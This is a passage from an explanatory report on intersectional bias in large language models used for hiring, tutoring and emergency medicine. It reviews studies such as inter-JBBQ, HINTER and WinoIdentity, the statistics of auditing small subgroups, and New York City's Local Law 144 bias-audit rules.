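so each attribute that matters increases the total variance.

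Other figures in the study suggest that income and college interact. High-income Indian students at an IIT received explanations 1.15 grade levels above those for low-income students at state colleges, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. The separate gaps for income and college in GPT-4o mini were 0.21 and 0.17, or 0.38 together. However, if income and college were unrelated in the 100 profiles, only about ten students would be in each group, so the groups could easily differ in disability or language as well.

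The effect of disability did not increase consistently with caste disadvantage. Disability lowered the level of the explanations by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, but by only 0.54 for students from Scheduled Castes, another official category of disadvantaged communities. It lowered the level by 0.74 for students in the general category, who are outside the groups that qualify for reserved places. The smaller penalty for Scheduled Caste students than for general-category students does not fit the idea that marginalisation always makes other disadvantages worse. However, the main text reports no regression with interaction terms to test whether these differences could be due to chance.

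Some of the results suggest that effects are roughly additive, because an advantage on one axis left the disadvantages on other axes in place. Disabled students at IITs still received explanations 0.68 grades simpler than those given to other IIT students. In the American profiles, some low-income rural students at Ivy League universities received simpler text than high-income urban students at community colleges.

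Whether a simpler explanation is a disadvantage depends on the student. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level is best for learning, and readability formulas measure word and sentence length, not teaching quality. The prompt also asked for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level" but gave the model only the student's profile. The experiment is good evidence that models treat poverty and disability as signs of lower ability when a prompt calls for a guess. A tutoring system that had a record of the student's work might rely less on those signs.

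### Recommendations in emergency medicine

In medicine, it is harder to decide which group a model treats worst. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer et al., 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without social information and 23 times with different descriptions of the patient's race, gender identity, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models gave 432,000 answers to four questions about urgency, further tests, treatment and the need for a mental health assessment.

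The largest differences were in mental health assessments. GPT-4o recommended one 73.3% more often for homeless patients than for the same patients without a label, and 40.6% more often for transgender men. Phi-3.5 mini, however, recommended assessments less often for Arab and Asian patients. Across all models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were slightly more likely to be classified as urgent. The models recommended advanced tests such as CT scans more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income patients.

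A higher number can therefore mean better or worse care. A patient classified as urgent sees a doctor sooner, but an unnecessary mental health assessment may reflect a stereotype and delay treatment of the actual illness. A Black patient with a low income might move up the queue because of one label and miss a scan because of the other. A single score that combined the two effects would hide both.

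Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the published version, which expanded the experiment to 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million recommendations. Recommendations for advanced tests again differed between high-income and low-income patients. These findings come from comparing labels such as "low-income" with other labels or with no label. They show that several attributes affect the recommendations, but not whether being both Black and homeless has a different effect from the sum of the separate effects.

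### The same attributes in different contexts

Intersectional effects can also depend on the situation. *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces inter-JBBQ, a Japanese test in the style of BBQ. Its 1,400 question pairs concern renting a home, finding a spouse, academic research and everyday manners. Each question describes two people by one or more attributes, such as gender, nationality and salary.

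GPT-4o correctly chose "unknown" for 99.9% of the ambiguous questions but answered only 57.9% correctly when the text gave the answer. The 70-billion-parameter instruct version of Swallow, a Japanese model family based on Llama 3.1, correctly answered 99.0% of ambiguous questions about manners but only 59.2% of those about marriage. A prompt that warned against bias raised this model's average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 85.3% to 91.8% but lowered it from 86.8% to 75.5% on questions where the text gave the answer.

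The researchers then looked at how individual answers changed as they added attributes. In one ambiguous question about doctorates in the humanities, the 70-billion-parameter base model chose a woman over a man. It switched to the man when both were from the United States, and back to the woman when both also earned 5 million yen. In a question about finding a spouse, it chose a woman over a transgender person at every step.

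Such a switch would be a clear sign of interaction if it were reliable. If the effects of attributes simply added together, giving both people the same extra attribute could not change the model's preference, because its effect would cancel out. But the example relies on single answers, and Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few questions per combination for statistical tests. The order of the answer options, which the test randomised, could also have caused a switch. The two questions differ in nationality, income and comparison group as well as topic, so they do not isolate the effect of context. The accuracy figures for whole topics are firmer evidence that context matters.

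*Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Muthiah and colleagues, 2026) also looks at context, by giving models a role to play. Five models answered the same five questions about work and education as each of six characters, including a disabled Black woman in an American company and a young male gamer. The associations in the answers changed with the character, most strongly in GPT-4o. The study cannot show whether the effects of the attributes add up or interact, because it did not test characters with only one of the attributes. It also used RoBERTa to help measure associations, and this older model's own stereotypes could affect the scores. The researchers describe their set of 260 sentences as a proof of concept.

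### Why the settings differ

The main experiments disagree about which group fares worst, and they differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the model did | How it learned the person's group | Group with the worst outcome | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matched CVs to jobs | Name | Black men | Worst-off group; interaction likely |
| An and colleagues | Scored single CVs | Name | Black men | Interaction |
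| Wang and colleagues | Chose between two CVs | Stated | Disabled white men | Addition |
| Gupta and colleagues | Wrote explanations | Stated | Students with several disadvantages | Worst-off group; addition plausible |
| Omar and colleagues | Advised on emergency care | Stated | Depends on the question | None of the three |

Low income and disability have the most consistent effects. Models gave low-income students simpler explanations and low-income patients fewer advanced tests. Most models also gave disabled students simpler explanations, and on average models chose disabled applicants less often. A person who is both poor and disabled may therefore face two penalties that add up, even if they don't interact. The hiring experiments in the table did not vary income, so they cannot show whether these penalties add up for job applicants.

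The effects of race and gender vary much more between settings, and the task is one reason. GPT-4o favoured women when it scored CVs, but gender made no significant difference in most of the tests with students. On inter-JBBQ, GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between two people when the text gave no answer, but it recommended far more mental health assessments for homeless patients. All these studies used the same model, so its age cannot explain the contrast, although the attributes and prompts also differed.

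The models' age does not explain the disagreement over Black job applicants either, because models of about the same age gave opposite results in different experiments. Six of the 20 instruct models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024, as do four of the five in VoxDev's summary. All but two of the 20 favoured Black candidates, including at least four of the six from 2024, whereas most of the models in VoxDev's summary penalised Black men. The most recent models in these hiring studies, such as GPT-5, are from 2025, so there is no comparable evidence for the newest systems.

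The way a CV signals race is a more promising explanation. Black men came last in the two experiments that used names, whereas models favoured Black candidates when the CV stated their race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) also found an effect of names, with 18 of 19 models rating texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people. Stating race explicitly may prompt a model to avoid discrimination in a way that a name does not.

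But names do not always lead to a penalty. The experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton used names and found that models favoured people of colour, and Wilson and Caliskan's overall result for race reversed when they chose different names. The best evidence that the type of signal matters comes from the moral dilemma experiment described earlier, in which replacing stated labels with puzzles widened the gap between Hispanic and white people but hardly changed the gap between women and men. This is consistent with hidden signals affecting racial gaps more than gender gaps, but solving a logic puzzle is a different task from reading a name on a CV.

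## Why compound disadvantage is hard to detect

Experiments on combined groups disagree partly because interactions are hard to measure. There are many possible groups, most of them contain few people, models may decline to choose between people, and names can suggest several attributes at once.

### The number of groups

Suppose an auditor sorts people by five attributes with 3, 6, 5, 2 and 4 values. The attributes define 20 groups when taken one at a time and $3\times6\times5\times2\times4=720$ when all five are combined. If the auditor also counts groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as disabled women of any race or age, the total is 2,519.

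If a model treats every group alike, 720 significance tests at the 5% level will produce an average of 36 false alarms, or one in every 20 tests. An auditor who publishes only the worst results will then report many disadvantages that don't exist. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts only if the probability of getting it by chance is below 0.00007. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the auditor then needs about three times as much data per group to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

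*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) tested early models on gender, disability and religion, and found that bias on a single attribute contributed to the scores of combined groups, with some exceptions. Single-attribute results therefore only partly predicted the combined ones, so auditors can't rely on them to skip most tests of combined groups.

### The amount of data

Even a single interaction needs far more data than a single-attribute gap. Suppose an auditor divides $N$ applicants equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The overall gender gap compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

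$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction effect combines the rates of four groups, each with a quarter of the applicants:

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the gender gap, so detecting an interaction as large as the gender gap takes four times the sample. Detecting one half that size takes 16 times the sample. The table shows the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level when a model shortlists about half of all applicants.

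| Effect | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| Gender gap of 4 percentage points | 4,900 |
| Interaction of 4 points | 19,600 |
| Interaction of 2 points | 78,400 |

Putting all four identities on the same CV removes the noise from differences between CVs, so the auditor needs fewer CVs. The interaction still has twice the standard error of the gender gap if the remaining noise is independent. If the CVs are invented, only the cost of running the model limits how many the auditor can use.

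Auditors who use records of real people can't create more members of a rare group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of American diabetes patients. One sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of the 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, 8 had fewer than ten patients.

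If a model selected a fifth of each group for extra care, the 95% margin of error for the selection rate would be about 3 percentage points for the 620 older women and 32 points for the 6 of them who are Hispanic. Herlihy and colleagues note that auditors usually leave such small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". In either case, the audit can't show how the model treats them.

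### Models that decline to choose

More questions don't help much if a model rarely gives an informative answer. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on the two intersectional sets of BBQ, the question-answering benchmark described earlier. One set combines race with gender, and the other combines race with socioeconomic status. The study kept only questions about two people who differ on both attributes, such as a white dentist and a Latino taxi driver. This left 5,232 questions on race and gender and 2,880 on race and socioeconomic status, half of them ambiguous.

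Five of the models correctly answered "unknown" to 82% to 91% of the ambiguous questions on race and class, and to at least 99% of those on race and gender. Llama 3 8B did so for only 46% and 24%, respectively. GPT-4o also tended to answer "unknown" to ambiguous questions on inter-JBBQ, the Japanese test.

A model that answers "unknown" 99% of the time chooses a person in only about 26 of the 2,616 ambiguous questions on race and gender. These questions cover up to 30 combinations of racial label and gender, so there is less than one such answer per group on average.

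Standard fairness measures can give extreme scores with so few answers. Differential fairness compares groups by the ratio of their rates, so it becomes infinite if one group never gets a favourable answer and another gets even one. The score was infinite in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On race and gender, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both had accuracies that round to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4 never chose a person and scored 0, which means perfect equality, while GPT-4o's score was infinite.

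The measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed to prevent fairness gerrymandering has the opposite problem, because it multiplies each group's gap by that group's share of the data. With 30 groups of equal size, a group whose rate is 50 percentage points from the average contributes only 0.017. The models' scores of 0 to 0.03 are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

The models had to give a definite answer more often when the text contained the answer. On race and class, all six models were more accurate when the correct answer matched a stereotype, by 10 to 18 percentage points, but on race and gender, five of the six were more accurate when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype, by 4 to 11 points. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that stereotypes have opposite effects on the two sets.

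The reversal is doubtful. For race and gender, the published accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype is identical to the published bias score for all six models. The two have different formulas, so one set of figures may be a copying error. If both are correct, questions that contradict a stereotype can make up only about 6% of the set, because accuracy on all questions is almost the same as accuracy on those that match a stereotype. The result for race and class is more credible, but it does not show an interaction. The researchers removed questions about people who differ on only one attribute, which were the most direct way to separate the effect of being Latino from that of driving a taxi.

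They also put 448 of the questions to each model 20 times, with a temperature of 1, to see whether the answers changed.

| Model | Average share of runs with the most common answer (%) | Average share of runs with the correct answer (%) | Ambiguous questions with at least one stereotyped answer (of 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.7 | 87.8 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.8 | 96.7 | 24 |
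| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5 | 93.8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 95.5 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4 | 55.3 | 224 |

Gemma was the most consistent model but was wrong more often than all the others except Llama, so some of its mistakes were consistent. Every model had at least one question on which it gave its most common answer in at most 55% of runs.

The last column includes every question with at least one stereotyped answer out of 20, so it overstates how often a user would see such an answer. But asking each question only once will miss many of these cases. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a stereotyped answer to a question, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 runs is 64%.

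### What a name suggests

Many audits rely on names, as does BBQ's set on race and class. In one item, the names Jesus Vazquez and Gary Walsh suggest ethnicity and sex, and the jobs taxi driver and dentist indicate class. But a name can also suggest class and age, which can make race and gender appear to interact when they don't.

Suppose a model ignores race and gender but lowers the chances of applicants who seem working-class by 10 percentage points. It classifies 70% of the Black men's names, 50% of the Black women's names and 40% of the white names of each gender as working-class. Black men then lose 7 points on average, Black women 5 and white applicants 4. Black women do 2 points better than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, although the model responds only to perceived class. An effect like this could partly explain the interaction that An and colleagues found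 with names.

Unclear names can also make a real interaction harder to detect. Suppose a model infers the intended race from 80% of names and the intended gender from 95%, and infers the opposite group from the rest. The measured racial gap is then $0.8-0.2=0.6$ of the true one, and the gender gap is 0.9 of the true one. The interaction depends on both inferences, so it shrinks to $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ of its true size. Detecting it takes about 3.4 times as much data as it would with unambiguous names.

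Stating the attributes avoids this confusion, but models may behave differently when they see an explicit label, as the experiment with moral dilemmas and puzzles showed. An auditor who uses both kinds of signal can check whether the result depends on which kind is used.

### Changing two attributes at once

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, automated the search for hidden intersectional bias, which single-attribute tests miss. The program works in four steps:

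1. It searches an existing text for two words that its dictionary links to different attributes, such as "black" and "man". The dictionary covers race, gender and body type and comes from a collection of social media posts.
2. It replaces one word, then the other, then both, which gives three altered texts.
3. It compares the grammar of each altered text with that of the original. The program discards a text if the number of sentences, the parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words differ too much.
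4. It gives the original and altered texts to the model and compares the outputs.

If $x$ is the original text, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts with one change, $x_{12}$ is the text with both and $f$ is the model's output, a hidden error has the form

$$f(x)=f(x_1)=f(x_2)\neq f(x_{12}).$$

The grammar check rejected 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts. In tests on legal documents, the rejected texts would have produced about ten times as many apparent errors as the valid texts. But the check cannot detect whether a replacement makes sense.

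Researchers tested 18 models on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. Changing two attributes at once altered the output, which counted as an error, for 14.61% of valid inputs. Tests that changed only one attribute missed 16.62% of these errors, so hidden errors occurred in about 2.4% of valid inputs.

A change in a model's output does not necessarily harm anyone. In one test, GPT-3.5 classified the tone of a film review as negative. Replacing "British" with "Pakistani" alone, or "people" with "trans women" alone, did not change its answer, but making both replacements changed it to "positive". This change hardly disadvantages anyone, and the two phrases describe different people, since the trans women in the altered review are entertainers and the Pakistanis are moviegoers. The example shows that the model is sensitive to a pair of words, but not how it treats Pakistani trans women.

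An error that appears only when two replacements are made together doesn't prove that they interact. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it considers that at least 50% likely, and it gives the original review 58%. If each replacement lowers this by 5 points, either one alone leaves the label positive at 53%, but both together lower it to 48% and make the label negative. Comparing probabilities instead of labels would show that the two effects just add up.

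The error rate also depends on the task. GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 7.12% when classifying film reviews, which have two possible labels, and 91.00% when assigning European Union laws several of 100 topics. A change in any topic counted as an error, and GPT-3.5 was poor at this task to begin with. Souani and colleagues did not measure how often replacing neutral words would change the output, so some of the errors may reflect general instability in the model's outputs.

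An auditor needs both single-attribute and two-attribute tests. Single-attribute tests missed 17.0% of the error-producing texts with two changes, and two-attribute tests missed 16.6% of those with one change. The researchers also report that single-attribute tests missed about five times as many texts (57,160 against 11,705), mainly because almost five times as many error-producing texts had two changes as had one.

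All the models are old, and the most recent are GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The program also changed only two attributes at a time because of the computing required. Running the models took about 5,500 GPU-days, and preparing the texts took far more time on CPUs.

### Differences in confidence

A model may give the right answer for every group but be much less sure for some of them. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, built a test called WinoIdentity to measure this. It uses sentences such as "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR", and the model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. Its confidence is

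$$C=P(\text{correct occupation})-P(\text{other occupation}).$$

If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 70% and "physician" 20%, $C$ is 0.5. A confident correct answer scores close to 1, and a negative score means the model gives the wrong person the higher probability.

Khan and colleagues took 1,575 sentences with male and female pronouns and added 25 descriptions, such as "young" or "immigrant", covering ten attributes. They described the person the pronoun refers to, the other person, or both, with contrasting descriptions. Together with the unmarked sentences, this gave 245,700 prompts for 50 groups. But the test combines gender with only one other attribute at a time. Combining all the attributes would create 12,288 groups and require more than 19 million sentences for just one of the three placements. The researchers name this growth as a limitation and suggest testing a sample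 of the combinations.

The next table shows the gap in average confidence between the highest and lowest groups when the description applied to the correct person. It covers sentences whose grammar allows only one answer. The neutral descriptions were words such as "relaxed" and "confused".

| Model | No description | Neutral description | Age | Sexual orientation | Rich or poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
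| Llama 3 70B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The neutral descriptions are a useful control that HInter lacks. They left the gap between men and women almost unchanged, so an extra adjective alone does not explain the large gaps for wealth and sexual orientation. However, "the poor nurse" can express sympathy instead of describing income, and the test can't distinguish the two meanings.

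Pythia appears fairest because it performs poorly on the task. Its average confidence on these sentences was only about 0.3 without any description, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap. An auditor therefore has to report the level of confidence along with the gap.

Confidence also fell when the description named a privileged group, such as "White" or "cisgender", though less than it did for disadvantaged groups. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on memorised text than on reasoning. Writers rarely mention that a nurse is cisgender, so the phrase may be rare in the training data.

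The clearest examples of double disadvantage come from male-dominated jobs. When "she" or "her" referred to a mechanic, Mistral's average confidence was −0.07 without a description, −0.11 for a transgender woman and −0.24 for a gay woman. Both combined groups did worse than women in general, but showing an interaction would also require comparing these drops with the changes for transgender and gay men. The gaps in the table don't distinguish an additive effect from an interaction either, because they compare only the highest and lowest groups.

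A later study of gender alone, *The Confidence Trap* (2026), found that in most of the models it tested, confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy for female pronouns than for male ones. If a company sends the cases a model is uncertain about to a human reviewer, the reviewer may therefore see too many cases from one group and too few from another. Neither study examined such a system, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a gap in confidence leads to practical harm.

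### Sharing data between groups

The multilevel models used earlier for small groups of annotators can also estimate how often a system rejects or misjudges people. For a group of $n$ people, the estimate again starts at the rate predicted from the separate attributes and moves a fraction $n/(n+k)$ of the way towards the observed rate. Here $k=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual outcomes and $\tau$ is the typical difference between a group's true and predicted rates.

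Suppose the separate effects predict that a system will reject 25% of elderly Hispanic women, but it rejects 3 of the 6 in the data. If $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, the statistical model's estimate of the rejection rate is about 27%, close to the prediction. With 620 women and the same observed rate of 50%, the estimate would be about 47%, because the model gives the observed rate more weight when the sample is larger.

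The multilevel estimate is biased towards the prediction. If the true rejection rate for the small group is 50%, the model will estimate about 27% on average, which hides almost all of the extra harm. In this example, the multilevel estimate has a smaller typical error than the raw rate unless the true rate is more than about 19 percentage points from the prediction. The method is therefore least accurate for a small group with a severe disadvantage that its separate attributes don't predict, which is the case an auditor would most want to find.

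Most groups are not so extreme, and sharing data helps on average. Herlihy and colleagues tested a related method on a conventional model that predicted which patients would soon return to hospital. The method combines regression on the attributes with a penalty on large effects. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared each estimate with the rate in the full data. Their method and two older ones that share data were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

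The gain in certainty was smaller. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. A margin of 32 points would shrink to 26 at best, which is still too wide to conclude much about six patients.

To test for interactions directly, an auditor can add interaction terms to the same regression, as Wang and colleagues did, and check whether it then fits significantly better. A negative result can simply mean that there is too little data. In the hospital samples, for instance, the researchers detected no group differences in how often the system missed patients who later returned, but they concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the system treated the groups equally.

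### New York City's audit rules

New York City has turned some of these statistical choices into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Employers who use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit of it every year and publish a summary of the results.

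The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the auditor must make these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women and white men. If a tool selects 40% of white women, the most selected group, and 24% of Black men, the impact ratio for Black men is 0.6. Publishing results for the combined groups reveals disparities that separate checks of race and sex can miss because they cancel out.

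The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for leaving it out (ADP TotalSource, 2026). The final rules also require a count of people whose category is unknown (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023).

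A group's percentage of applicants is a poor guide to whether it is large enough to measure. Under a 2% threshold, an auditor could leave out a group of 199 among 10,000 applicants, although a selection rate of 20% would have a margin of error of only about 6 points. The auditor would have to include a group of four among 200 applicants, even though the margin for the same rate would be about 39 points.

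Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate also makes chance differences look larger. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and selects 20% of applicants on average, and the audit covers 14 groups of 100 people. By chance, the highest rate will typically be about 27% and the lowest about 13%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.5. The rules set no minimum ratio, so readers of the audit have to judge whether a low ratio is evidence of bias, and they can do that only if they know the group sizes.

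The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability, age or income. An audit that met every requirement could therefore miss the penalty for disabled applicants that Wang and colleagues found in current models.

The rules have been in force since July 5, 2023, and NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still lists them as adopted. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was developing a more concrete strategy to regulate AI's effects on workers and consumers. A November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has gained money and staff under a new commissioner. That forecast covers the department's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence that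 the city will check more bias audits.
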